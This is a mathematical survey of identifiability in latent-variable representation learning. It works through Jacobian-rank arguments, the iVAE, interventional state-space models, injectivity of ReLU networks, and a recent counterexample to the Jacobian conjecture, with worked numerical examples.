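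Σᵢ [Δ_rℓᵢ′ · ∂²Tᵢ/∂y_j∂y_k + Δ_rℓᵢ″ · (∂Tᵢ/∂y_j)(∂Tᵢ/∂y_k)] = 0,

where Δ_r stands for the difference between a_r and a₀. The 2n actions provide 2n linear equations. The unknowns are the n mixed derivatives and the n products of first derivatives, and the matrix of coefficients is Lᵀ. Because L is invertible, all the unknowns are zero.

In particular, (∂Tᵢ/∂y_j)(∂Tᵢ/∂y_k) = 0 for every pair of features, so each latent responds to at most one feature at any given point. The Jacobian of T is invertible and has no zero row, so each latent matches exactly one feature. By continuity the matching cannot switch within a connected latent domain. If the domain is a box, with an interval for each latent, every feature is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of a single latent. This also makes h injective on the whole box. (Sparsity and other constraints can single out latents too.)

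### Two latents with numbers

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the derivatives are ℓ′ = −(z − μ)/σ² and ℓ″ = −1/σ². Two latents require five actions. Suppose that, for some fixed previous state, they have these effects:

| Action | Means | Variances | Column of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | reference |
| a₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| a₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
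| a₃ | (0, 0) | (½, 1) | (−z₁, 0, −1, 0) |
| a₄ | (0, 0) | (1, ½) | (0, −z₂, 0, −1) |

L is triangular with determinant 1 at every z, so the variation condition holds. If h flattened the direction (1, −1) at some point, every column of V would be perpendicular to (1, −1) there. The first column is (1, 0), whose dot product with (1, −1) is 1, so h does not flatten that direction anywhere.

Now suppose the actions change only the means. The last two rows of L are zero, so L is singular. V still has rank 2 if the means move in two independent directions, so the rank step still works, but the mixed-derivative step fails. The features (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent normal variables with variance 1 under every action, so a Gaussian transition model fits them just as well as it fits z₁ and z₂.

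With still less variation, full rank is no longer guaranteed. If each action shifts both means by the same amount b, the log-ratio to the reference action is b(z₁ + z₂) − b², and every column of V is a multiple of (1, 1). With b = 1, for example, the points (0.3, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.1) both have a log-ratio of 0. An encoder that outputs only z₁ + z₂ keeps all the information the latents contain about the action, even though its Jacobian maps (1, −1) to zero everywhere. Requiring uniform features would still exclude this encoder.

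### The rank step in the identifiable variational autoencoder

Subtracting the equations for different conditions to cancel unknown terms is an older technique. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020) used it in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* for a variational autoencoder, a model that learns a distribution over latents together with a decoder. Their version, the iVAE, also uses an observed variable u, such as a class label or a time segment, which changes the distribution of the latents. Given u, the latents are independent, and each log-density is a fixed function plus k terms of the form S(zᵢ)θ(u). For a normal distribution with changing variance, k = 1, S(z) = z² and θ = −1/(2σ²). If the mean changes as well, k = 2 and the two functions S are z and z².

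The variation condition requires nk + 1 values of u for which the differences in the parameters θ form an invertible matrix. Now compare the true model with a learned model that produces the same distribution of observations for every u. Subtracting the equation for one value of u removes the Jacobian terms and the fixed functions. Inverting the matrix of parameter differences then gives

S(z) = A Ŝ(h(z)) + c,

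where S(z) lists all the statistics, Ŝ contains those of the learned model, and A and c are constant.

The rank step shows that A is invertible. For k = 1, differentiation gives J_S(z) = A J_Ŝ(h(z)) J_h(z). J_S is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the derivatives of the statistics. It has rank n at any point where all of these derivatives are nonzero, so A must also have rank n. For k > 1, the Jacobian at one point has only n columns, too few to show that A, which has nk rows, has full rank. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore place Jacobians from k points side by side. For example, with the statistics z and z², the derivatives are (1, 0) at z = 0 and (1, 2) at z = 1. These vectors are linearly independent, so two points are enough.

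A is constant, so its rank needs checking only once, whereas the rank of J_h can change from point to point. If only the variances vary, the derivative of S is 2zᵢ, so the equation doesn't show that J_h has full rank where a latent is zero. The map h is still injective, because Khemakhem and colleagues assume that both the true and the learned decoder are injective.

*Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (Hızlı, Yıldız and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption for latents that evolve over time. It requires 2n values of an auxiliary variable with sufficiently different effects, and its mixed-derivative step resembles that of Liu and colleagues. But it obtains a bijection between true and learned latents from injective decoders and matching observation densities, without a rank argument. The proof then takes the logarithm of the Jacobian determinant, which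 requires the determinant to be nonzero. A smooth bijection can have a zero determinant, as z³ does at z = 0.

### Interventional state-space models

Variation over time can replace variation between conditions. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, study brain recordings during electrical stimulation. In their model, z = F(z⁻) + noise, where F is an unknown smooth function and the noise is Gaussian with a fixed covariance matrix Σ. Consider a second model, with F̂ and Σ̂, that produces the same observations, and let h map the latents of the first model to those of the second. Taking a mixed derivative of the log transition densities, once in z and once in z⁻, removes the Jacobian terms and leaves

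Σ⁻¹ J_F(z⁻) = J_h(z)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ J_F̂(h(z⁻)) J_h(z⁻).

Tolle and colleagues assume that J_F has full rank at one point, so by continuity it has full rank in a neighbourhood of that point. For any z⁻ in this neighbourhood, the left side is invertible, so every factor on the right is invertible too. The neighbourhood matters because matching distributions imply the equation only outside a set of probability zero, and a single point could lie in that set.

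The Gaussian noise can carry the state from z⁻ to any z, so J_h(z) is invertible throughout latent space. This already follows from the theorem's assumption that the decoders have smooth inverses. The equation can be solved for J_h(z), and the solution depends only on z⁻, so J_h is constant and h is affine. With one latent and unit noise variances, the equation is F′(z⁻) = h′(z) F̂′(h(z⁻)) h′(z⁻). If z⁻ is fixed at a point where F′ is not zero, h′(z) must be the same for every z. If F′ were zero everywhere, successive states would be independent and both sides would be zero.

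Interventions narrow the affine map h(z) = Mz + c further. A hard intervention sets some latents from outside, so that they no longer depend on the previous state. Let D be the diagonal matrix with 0 for each latent under intervention and 1 for the others, and let D̂ be its counterpart in the second model. Comparing how the average next state depends on z⁻, with and without the intervention, gives MDJ_F = D̂MJ_F. Since J_F is invertible somewhere,

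MD = D̂M.

An entry of M can therefore be nonzero only if it connects latents with the same intervention status. If for every pair of latents some intervention affects exactly one of them, M reduces to a permutation with rescaling. Four latents need only two interventions, for instance one on latents 1 and 2 and another on latents 1 and 3. The proof also requires that the latents can reach every part of latent space under each intervention.

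### How demanding the variation condition is

For ten latents, the condition of Liu and colleagues requires 21 actions. The iVAE also needs 21 conditions when both means and variances vary, but 11 when each latent has one changing parameter. The number of changes matters less than whether they are independent. Khemakhem and colleagues argue that parameters drawn independently at random satisfy their condition with probability one. In their example, two latents have variances u and u². With u = 1, 2 and 3, the matrix of differences in −1/(2σ²) has columns (1/4, 3/8) and (1/3, 4/9) and determinant −1/72, so the condition holds. If the variances were u and 2u instead, the two parameters would be proportional, and the condition would fail however many values u took. Real environments can easily resemble the second case, since one cause, such as a change in temperature, may affect many latents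 together.

Liu and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Gaussian latents have fixed means and only their variances vary, then Δℓᵢ′ equals (zᵢ − μᵢ) times Δℓᵢ″, so L is singular at every z, however many actions there are. Khemakhem and colleagues still prove recovery up to permutation and one function per latent here, because the statistic z² is not monotonic. Neither approach rules out rotations when only the means of Gaussian latents change.

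An arbitrarily small change between actions is enough when the densities are exact, but with finite data the changes must be larger than the errors in the estimated densities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the condition cannot be checked directly, because it concerns unobserved latents. Good reconstruction cannot replace such a check. In simulations by Tolle and colleagues, reconstruction accuracy was close to its ceiling even when latent recovery failed. In the same simulations, increasing the number of interventions from none to about 600 raised the accuracy of the recovered latents from near chance to near its ceiling.

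### Whether training can reach the optimum

Liu and colleagues start from an optimum that attains the lower bound of the loss. As noted earlier, uniform features conflict with latents that depend on each other. The paper's Gaussian transition model is another obstacle because it can never match the features exactly. The features lie between 0 and 1, but a normal distribution always puts some probability outside that interval.

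The mismatch is not negligible in the simulations, where the logarithm of the predicted variance cannot fall below −1, which keeps the standard deviation above 0.6. Even a prediction centred at 0.5 then puts about 41% of its probability outside the interval. The training loss also replaces the entropy with a contrastive term, which approximates the entropy only when a smoothing width, here equal to the standard deviation, tends to zero. A width of 0.6 is large for features confined to an interval of length 1. The encoders still recovered single latents well, but this result doesn't follow from the theorem because its premises don't hold in these simulations.

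For the iVAE, the true parameters maximise the likelihood by definition, provided that the model class contains them. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that training recovers these parameters, up to the ambiguity in S, given infinite data, full optimisation and an encoder family that contains the exact distribution of the latents given the data. In their experiments, the encoder family is Gaussians with independent coordinates, but the exact distribution generally doesn't have this form when the mixing function is curved and the observations are noisy.

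As with entropy, a near-optimal loss does not guarantee full rank at every point. For example, suppose a single latent is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 or 1 depending on which of two equally likely actions is taken. An encoder that is constant between 0.45 and 0.55 and increasing elsewhere has zero derivative inside that interval, but it loses only about 0.003% of the information about the action.

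## What dimension and smoothness must satisfy

The derivations so far treat h as a smooth map, usually with as many features as latents. In practice the number of latents n is unknown, encoders often have more features than the data have degrees of freedom, and many encoders are ReLU networks, which are not differentiable everywhere. These differences affect what full rank means and what it implies.

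### Fewer features than latents

An encoder with fewer features than latents cannot be injective. If h is smooth, its Jacobian has rank at most m. Choose a point where the rank takes its largest value, r. Some r-by-r block of J_h has a nonzero determinant there and, by continuity, at all nearby points, so the rank is r throughout a neighbourhood. The constant rank theorem then provides local coordinates for latents and features in which h is

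(z₁, …, zₙ) ↦ (z₁, …, z_r, 0, …, 0).

Since r < n, changing the last latent coordinate has no effect on the features.

A map h from n latent variables to m features cannot be injective when m < n, even if h is only continuous. By the invariance of domain theorem, a continuous injective map from an open set in n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space has an open image. If h were injective, appending n − m zeros to its features would give a continuous injective map into n-dimensional space. But the image of that map would lie in a hyperplane, which contains no nonempty open set.

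The n in this count is the number of latents that can vary freely. If the temperature in a circuit is always the same function of the current, the pair lies on a curve, and one feature may be enough to represent both.

The same restriction applies to the mixing function. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) assumes at least as many observed variables as latents. To show why, it uses the projection f(z₁, z₂) = z₁ as an example. No transformation of z₂ changes the data, so the data contain no information about z₂.

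### As many features as latents

With m = n, J_h has full rank exactly where its determinant is nonzero. If the latent domain is connected, an injective h cannot preserve orientation at one point and reverse it at another. So if the determinant is positive at one point and negative at another, h is not injective, even if no one has found two latent points with the same features. For example, the folding map (z₁², z₂) on the square (−1, 1)² has Jacobian determinant 2z₁, which takes both signs, so the map is not injective.

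Passing the test proves little. The map

(z₁, z₂) ↦ (z₁² − z₂², 2z₁z₂)

has determinant 4(z₁² + z₂²), which is positive everywhere except at the origin. But z and −z have the same features, so h is not injective on any neighbourhood of the origin, however small. Here a single point without full rank is enough to destroy local injectivity, whereas (z₁³, z₂) lacks full rank along a whole line and is still injective.

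### More features than latents

With m > n, the condition is that J_h has rank n. The features then lie on an n-dimensional surface in m-dimensional space. This surface has volume zero, so the features have no density there and cannot be uniform on the m-dimensional cube. To use the density bound, one has to measure density per unit of n-dimensional surface and replace |det J_h| with

√det(J_hᵀ J_h).

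A differentiable map h from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, with m ≥ n, scales small n-dimensional volumes by √det(J_hᵀ J_h), which equals |det J_h| when m = n. Khemakhem and colleagues use the same factor for decoders with more outputs than latents.

For example, let two latents generate observations on a bowl-shaped surface in three dimensions:

f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² + z₂²).

The columns of J_f are (1, 0, 2z₁) and (0, 1, 2z₂), and the volume factor is √(1 + 4z₁² + 4z₂²). At (1, 1) it equals 3, so f maps a small latent square there to a patch of the bowl with about three times its area.

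As with exact reconstruction, the condition on the encoder involves only directions tangent to the data. If J_f has rank n, then J_h = J_g J_f has rank n exactly when J_g maps no nonzero tangent vector to zero.

On the bowl f(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁² + z₂²), the tangent vectors have the form (a, b, 2az₁ + 2bz₂). The encoder (x₁, x₂) maps only multiples of (0, 0, 1) to zero, and no nonzero multiple is tangent, because a = b = 0 makes the third entry zero. The encoder (x₁, x₃) maps (0, 1, 0) to zero, and this vector is tangent wherever z₂ = 0. Its composition with f is (z₁, z₁² + z₂²), which has Jacobian determinant 2z₂ and gives (z₁, z₂) and (z₁, −z₂) the same features. Both encoders have a J_g of rank 2 everywhere, so the rank of J_g alone does not determine whether an encoder recovers the latent variables up to an invertible map.

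*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) turns the volume factor into a training objective. It maximises the average of log det(J_f̂ᵀ J_f̂) for the learned decoder f̂, subject to exact reconstruction and a limit on the size of each row of J_f̂. The proof sets J_f̂ J_g equal to the identity matrix, which is impossible when there are more observed variables than latents, because the product has rank at most n. On the bowl, with g = (x₁, x₂) and f̂(y₁, y₂) = (y₁, y₂, y₁² + y₂²), the product maps (0, 0, 1) to zero. But it leaves every tangent vector unchanged, which is all the proof needs to show that J_h has full rank.

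Recovering individual latents this way requires more observed variables than injectivity does. Nguyen and Fu's theorem needs at least 2n observed variables for n latents, because every latent must dominate one observed variable that it raises and another that it lowers. In simulations with three latents, the average R² between true and recovered latents was 0.90 with 40 observed variables, 0.64 with five and 0.55 with three.

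Extra features make injectivity easier. Suppose f is injective with full rank, so the data form a smooth n-dimensional surface. By an argument due to Hassler Whitney, h then has full rank for almost every linear encoder with 2n features, and is injective for almost every linear encoder with 2n + 1. For example, the shadow of a closed loop on a plane usually has no sharp corners but may well cross itself. With two latents, five random weighted sums of the pixels almost surely determine both latents without any training. Recovery up to an arbitrary invertible map is therefore a weak result when m is large.

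When m > n, an injective map with full rank can still have a discontinuous inverse. For example, the map t ↦ (sin t, sin 2t) on the interval (−π, π) is injective and has full rank, and it traces a figure eight. As t approaches π, its features approach those of t = 0, so two very different latent values can have almost identical features. Invariance of domain rules this out for m = n. For m > n, it is enough to assume also that the latent domain is compact or, more generally, that h is proper.

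### Guessing the number of latents

Since the number of latents n is unknown, practitioners have to guess the encoder's output dimension m, and a bad guess may not show up in the training loss. For example, if two independent latents are uniform on (0, 1), an encoder that outputs only z₁ has uniform features and so reaches maximum entropy, even though the second latent is missing.

If m is too large, no smooth encoder can make the features uniform, but some can appear to. With one latent z and two features, let the first feature be z and the second a wave that rises and falls N times between 0 and 1. For large N, the curve passes close to every point of the square, so an entropy estimate that smooths over distances larger than 1/N can be close to the maximum. This encoder is injective, but its second feature adds only rapid oscillation.

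Reconstruction error is more informative if the networks are not too flexible. Suppose that two independent latents are uniform on the unit square and that the decoder maps a single feature to a path along ten parallel lines, 0.1 apart. An encoder that sends each point to the nearest place on the path has a mean squared error of 0.00083. This encoder jumps between lines, but a steep continuous one does nearly as well. One feature therefore explains 99.5% of the variance of the two latents, although it cannot be an injective function of them.

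Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, choose m by looking for a bend in the loss curve. In a simulation with two latents and ten observed variables, the loss falls sharply from m = 1 to m = 2 and then levels off. On single-cell gene-expression data there is no clear bend, and they go one step beyond the most visible candidate, m = 2. Erring upwards makes sense because extra features don't rule out injectivity, as too few would. However, Sola and colleagues rely on a theorem by Kivva and colleagues for recovery up to an affine map. That theorem compares models with the same number of latents, so it doesn't cover a wrong choice of m.

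### Why h must be continuous

Without continuity, "up to an invertible map" means almost nothing. A bijection exists between the line and the plane, so a single number can encode any number of latents. One way to get close to such a bijection is to interleave decimal digits. The pair (0.12, 0.98) becomes 0.1928, and reading off every other digit recovers both values. (Numbers with two decimal expansions, such as 0.5 and 0.4999…, need a convention.)

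This encoder keeps all the information but is useless in practice. It maps (0.1999, 0.5) to 0.15909090 and (0.2, 0.5) to 0.25, so a tiny change in one latent makes the feature jump. Information-theoretic arguments cannot exclude it, since they depend only on whether the features determine the latents. Excluding it requires a restriction on the encoder, and continuity is enough because invariance of domain then applies.

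### Injectivity without full rank

A smooth map can be injective without having full rank everywhere. For example, z³ is injective, but its derivative is zero at z = 0. An injective smooth map must still have full rank on a dense open set, meaning that every ball in latent space contains points of full rank. If some ball contained none, the rank would reach a maximum r < n at some point in that ball, and by the constant rank theorem the map would send distinct latent points near it to the same features.

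A dense open set can still be small. From the interval [0, 1], remove the middle quarter, then an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the next four, and so on. The gaps have a total length of 1/2, and every interval contains part of a gap. Let h be a function whose derivative h′(z) is the distance from z to the nearest point outside the gaps. Then h′ is continuous, and h is strictly increasing because h′ is positive in every gap. But h′ is zero on a set of length 1/2, so this injective map lacks full rank on half of its domain. If z is uniform, h sends half the probability to a set of length zero, and the features have no density. The density argument therefore excludes this map, which injectivity alone would allow.

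Injectivity does not imply a full-rank Jacobian, but some proofs rely on that inference. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the mixing function is injective and, for one of their theorems, that it has continuous first derivatives, but they do not assume that its inverse is differentiable. In the proof of their first theorem, they write that the learned decoder is injective, "hence its Jacobian is full rank too". The function x = z³ is a counterexample because it satisfies their assumptions about the mixing function, yet its derivative is zero at z = 0.

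There the inference supports only a side remark, but it matters more in their proof for latents whose distributions have one changing parameter. Let v be the map from learned to true latents. The proof needs the set on which one coordinate of v is constant to have dimension n − 1, and it derives this from a gradient that is nonzero "by invertibility". The gradient may vanish, but the conclusion still holds by an argument that uses no derivatives. The proof takes v to be continuous and injective, so by invariance of domain v has a continuous inverse. This inverse maps part of an (n − 1)-dimensional hyperplane one-to-one onto the set, so the set cannot fit into n − 2 dimensions.

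Nguyen and Fu similarly write that f is injective, "implying" a full-rank Jacobian. Their proof is still correct, because their model defines f as a diffeomorphism onto the data surface, which guarantees a full-rank Jacobian.

### Folds in ReLU encoders

A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise affine, meaning it divides the input space into regions and applies a fixed matrix and offset in each. The Jacobian usually doesn't exist on the boundaries between regions, so the inverse function theorem does not apply there.

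A ReLU encoder can have a full-rank Jacobian almost everywhere and still not be invertible. For example, the absolute value, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), has derivative −1 or 1 everywhere except at z = 0, but it maps z and −z to the same feature. If z is uniform on (−1, 1), then |z| is uniform on (0, 1) and has the maximum entropy on that interval. A ReLU encoder can therefore fold the latent space without the fold being detectable in the feature density, whereas a smooth fold such as z² makes the density go to infinity at the fold.

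Smooth activation functions remove this problem only at the exact optimum. The function √(z² + 0.0001) − 0.01 is a slightly rounded absolute value. It is smooth but still two-to-one, and its features have an entropy of about −0.016, compared with a maximum of 0. That gap is probably too small to detect reliably during training.

Frank Clarke's version of the inverse function theorem covers maps with kinks. It guarantees that a piecewise affine map is invertible near a point if every weighted average of the Jacobians of the regions that meet there is invertible. The condition fails for |z| at 0 because the two slopes, −1 and 1, average to 0. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number such as 0.01, so every average of its slopes is positive and the condition holds.

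### Weak injectivity and piecewise affine decoders

Kivva and colleagues prove identifiability for piecewise affine decoders without using the Jacobian argument. Their latents follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions with an unknown number of components, and the observations are f(z), possibly with noise of a known distribution. Besides injectivity itself, they use two weaker properties of f:

- **Observably injective:** the values that come from several latent points make up a set of volume zero within the image.
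- **Weakly injective:** somewhere in the image there is a small region where every value comes from one latent point, and the values that come from infinitely many points have volume zero.

In the following examples, the zigzag equals z + 2 for z < −1, −z for −1 ≤ z ≤ 1, and z − 2 for z > 1. Each output value between −1 and 1 comes from three latent points, and each value outside that range comes from only one.

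| Function of z | Injective | Observably injective | Weakly injective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | yes | yes | yes |
| ReLU | no | yes | yes |
| Zigzag | no | no | yes |
| Absolute value | no | no | no |

"Observably injective" is weaker than it sounds, because it counts output values by volume rather than by probability. If z is a standard normal variable, ReLU(z) is 0 half the time, and from a 0 we can tell only that z was not positive. Applying ReLU separately to ten independent standard normal latents still gives an observably injective map, but an observation determines all ten latents only if all of them are positive, which has probability 1/1,024.

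Weak injectivity is enough to identify the distribution of the latents up to an affine map. If two such models produce the same data distribution, there is a small region of the data surface where both decoders are affine and one-to-one. In that region, the two latent distributions must agree after an affine change of coordinates. Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, and two analytic functions that agree on a small ball agree everywhere, so the match extends to the whole latent space. If the decoder f is also continuous and injective, it is identifiable up to an affine map too, and h is affine.

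The conclusion is false for the absolute value, which is not weakly injective. Kivva and colleagues take two mixtures of three equally likely Gaussians with equal variances. The means are −2, −1 and 3 in the first mixture and −2, 1 and 3 in the second. Taking absolute values gives the same distribution, but the gaps between the means are 1 and 4 in the first mixture and 3 and 2 in the second, so no affine map turns one mixture into the other.

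The theorem requires the true mixing function to be exactly piecewise affine, and a close approximation is not enough. For example, if two latents are independent standard normal variables, rotating each point of the plane by an angle equal to its squared distance from the origin leaves their distribution unchanged, although this map is far from affine. A piecewise affine network can approximate the map as closely as desired on any bounded region, so decoders with and without the approximation produce almost the same data from very different latents. Under the theorem, infinite data would distinguish these decoders, but a finite sample may not. Kivva and colleagues leave the finite-sample question open.

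### Which networks are injective

A ReLU layer needs at least 2n units to be injective on all of n-dimensional space. Far enough from the origin in almost any direction, the offsets do not affect which units are active. A unit is then active if its weight vector has a positive inner product with the direction, so no unit is active in both a direction and its opposite. In each of the two directions, the active units must include n with linearly independent weight vectors, or the layer would be constant along some line segment. A layer that outputs ReLU(zᵢ) and ReLU(−zᵢ) for each latent zᵢ is injective with exactly 2n units.

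Kivva and colleagues state a weaker condition for observable injectivity: no layer of the ReLU network is narrower than the one before, and the image has dimension n. This is correct if all layers have n units, but it fails when the widths grow. Let the first layer compute u = ReLU(z) and v = ReLU(−z), and let the second compute

ReLU(u + v) and ReLU(−u − 2v).

The decoder's output is (|z|, 0), which sends z and −z to the same point and so is not even weakly injective. The widths are 1, 2 and 2, all weight matrices have full column rank, and small changes to the weights do not remove this fold. The proof does not account for wider layers in which a large part of the data surface can lie where some units are inactive. Weak injectivity must therefore be assumed separately for ReLU decoders, because the layer widths do not guarantee it.

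The corresponding result for leaky ReLU networks is correct. If no layer is narrower than the one before, almost every choice of weights makes each matrix injective. The activation is also injective, so the whole network is too. The guarantee fails if a layer narrows. Kivva and colleagues construct a leaky ReLU network with widths 1, 2, 2 and 1 that computes |z|/2, which is not injective.

This limits the result to decoders that widen from latents to data. Encoders usually narrow from thousands of pixels to a few features, so their architecture cannot guarantee that they are injective on the data. Even decoders often violate the condition. In one of Kivva and colleagues' experiments, the decoder has widths 2, 64, 512, 512 and 2, so it narrows at the last step. With the same hidden layers, they trained a model five times on each of three other synthetic data sets. The average correlation between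 latents from different runs was 0.83 to 0.91, and rose to 0.99 after an affine alignment. We would expect this if the model recovers the latents up to an affine map, although the experiment compared the runs with each other and not with the true latents.

### Discrete latents and discrete observations

Some latents, such as the type of object in a picture, have only a few possible values. A Jacobian has no column for such a latent, because the latent cannot change by a small amount. Injectivity is still defined but no longer restricts dimension. For example, the single feature 4a + 2b + c determines three binary latents a, b and c. Continuity adds no restriction either, since every function on a finite set is continuous. "Up to an invertible map" then means up to a relabelling of the values.

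When some latents are discrete and others continuous, the Jacobian argument applies to the continuous ones separately for each value of the discrete ones, so it does not rule out different discrete values producing the same features. For example, with a binary latent u and a continuous latent z in (0, 1), the features z + 2u and z + u/2 both have derivative 1 in z. The values of z + 2u lie in (0, 1) when u = 0 and in (2, 3) when u = 1, so they never overlap. But z + u/2 equals 0.7 at both (u, z) = (0, 0.7) and (1, 0.2).

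In the model of Kivva and colleagues, the discrete latent determines which Gaussian component z comes from. Their theorem identifies the components and their probabilities up to relabelling, but this doesn't make the component a function of the observation. If two equally likely components have means −1 and 1 and variance 1, even the best guess of the component from the exact value of z is wrong 16% of the time.

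The number of discrete latents is also ambiguous, because two binary variables can always be merged into one variable with four values. To rule this out, Kivva and colleagues seek the largest possible number of discrete variables and add further conditions. For example, the continuous latents that depend directly on one discrete variable must not be a subset of those that depend directly on another.

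Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories*, apply this theory to patients in hidden classes whose health follows different courses. If the decoder is continuous, injective and piecewise affine, and the noise distribution is known, the class proportions and the typical course of each class are identifiable up to relabelling, but the latent coordinates are identifiable only up to an affine map. They simulated three classes with a smooth decoder, which the theorem does not cover. When visits were missing completely at random, the adjusted Rand index was 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true classes and about 0 means chance. Patients had about 20 visits each, so even classes that overlap at any single visit could be told apart.

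Discrete observations rule out an injective mixing function, because a continuous latent has uncountably many values and d binary observations have at most 2^d. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their theorem covered discrete observations, but they withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery is still possible, which is plausible because the probabilities of the observations can be an injective function of the latents even when the observations are not. Digital images are also discrete, but with 256 brightness levels per pixel, a continuous model is usually a good approximation.

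## From local to global injectivity

Full rank gives h a smooth inverse near each latent point, but two distant points can still have the same features. This happens in the earlier examples of angle doubling on the circle and the exponential map (exp(z₁) cos z₂, exp(z₁) sin z₂), which repeats whenever z₂ increases by 2π.

In both cases the features go around a hole. For the circle the hole is its middle, and for the exponential map it is the origin, which the map never reaches. A connected space without such holes is simply connected, meaning that every closed loop in it can shrink continuously to a point. The plane, the open square and the ordinary sphere are simply connected, but the circle and the plane without its origin are not. Even between simply connected spaces, maps with full rank can fail to be injective.

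### A two-to-one map of the square

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) constructs a family of smooth maps from the open unit square to itself that preserve the uniform distribution and have a constant determinant k. The case k = 2 takes two steps:

1. Send (z₁, z₂) to the point of the unit disc with radius √z₁ and angle 4πz₂. This step has determinant 2π and covers the disc twice.
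2. Map the disc back to the square, one-to-one and with determinant 1/π. The Darmois construction does this. The first feature is the share of the disc's area to the left of the point, and the second is the point's relative height on its vertical chord.

The composition has determinant 2 everywhere. The latent points (0.25, 0.125) and (0.25, 0.625) both map to the point (0, 0.5) of the disc, which maps to the features (0.5, 0.75). If z is uniform, almost every feature value comes from two latent points, each of which contributes 1/2 to the density, so the features are also uniform. The features don't determine the latents, even though they have maximum entropy and h has full rank.

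This is possible because of the centre of the disc, which corresponds to z₁ = 0, an edge of the square that lies outside the latent domain. As z₁ tends to 0, the latents approach that edge, while the features converge to (0.5, 0.5), an interior point of the disc that is not in the image of h.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

Even for polynomial maps, local injectivity everywhere may not imply global injectivity. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller, held that a polynomial map from n-dimensional complex space to itself has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. According to the blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic and found the counterexample with the AI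 model Claude Fable 5.

Let x, y and z be the three latent variables for the moment, and a, b and c the features. The map is

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 at every point. At x = y = 0, for example, the Jacobian has rows (0, 0, 1), (3z, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Yet three rational points have the same image:

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0).

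Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the determinant and the three points with the proof assistant Isabelle. They also multiplied the first feature by −1/2 to make the determinant exactly 1. They extended the counterexample from three dimensions to every higher dimension by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

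The map has real coefficients, so it also serves as an example with three real latents. To find all latent points with given features (a, b, c), suppose first that c ≠ 0. The third equation is c = x(2 − 3xy − x²z), so x cannot be zero. Let s = 1/x and v = y + 1/x. Then 1 + xy = v/s, and the third equation gives z = 5s² − 3vs − cs³. Substituting these into the first two equations cancels most terms and leaves

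b = 4v + 2s − 3cv² and a = v² + vs − cv³.

Now define the cubic polynomial

P(v) = cv³ − 2v² + bv − 2a.

The equation for b becomes s = P′(v)/2, and substituting this into the equation for a gives P(v) = 0. Every latent point therefore gives a root v of P, which is simple because P′(v) = 2/x ≠ 0. Conversely, each simple real root v gives exactly one latent point, with x = 2/P′(v), y = v − 1/x and z as above.

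For the features (−1, −1, 1), the polynomial is v³ − 2v² − v + 2 = (v + 1)(v − 1)(v − 2):

| Root v | P′(v) | Latent point (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | (1/3, −4, 27) |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, 2, 9) |
| 2 | 3 | (2/3, 1/2, −9/8) |

When c = 0, one latent point is (0, b, a − 4b²), and the others come from the simple roots of the remaining quadratic. Alpöge's three points arise this way, with the quadratic having roots 1/2 and −1/2. No feature value has more than three preimages.

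In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao explains where the cubic comes from. The map is a disguised multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and v is, up to sign, the root of the linear factor. A cubic with three different roots splits into such factors in three ways, so the map is three-to-one. It is still locally invertible because a normalisation keeps the root of the linear factor apart from the two roots of the quadratic, so one can still tell which root belongs to which factor after a small change in the cubic.

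The formula x = 2/P′(v) also shows what happens when roots merge. Take a = 0, c = 1 and b = 1 − ε², so that the roots are 0, 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The two roots near 1 have

x = −1/(ε(1 − ε)) and x = 1/(ε(1 + ε)).

For ε = 0.01 these are about −101 and 99. As ε tends to 0, the features converge to (0, 1, 1), but both latent points diverge to infinity. In the limit only the root 0 is simple, so (2, −1/2, 9/8) is the only latent point with features (0, 1, 1). If all three roots coincide, the features have no preimage. For example, the features (1/3, 2, 2/3) give P(v) = (2/3)(v − 1)³, so no latent point maps to them.

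The density argument cannot rule out several latent points mapping to the same features. If the latents have a bounded density, such as a normal density, the features' density is at most 3/2 times that bound, because at most three latent points contribute and each contributes half its own density. The bound on the determinant then correctly implies full rank at every point.

### Hadamard's theorem

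In both examples, latent points escape to infinity or to the edge of their domain while their features converge to a point in the target. This cannot happen if the map is proper, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. As long as the features stay in a compact subset of the target, the latents stay in a compact subset of their domain.

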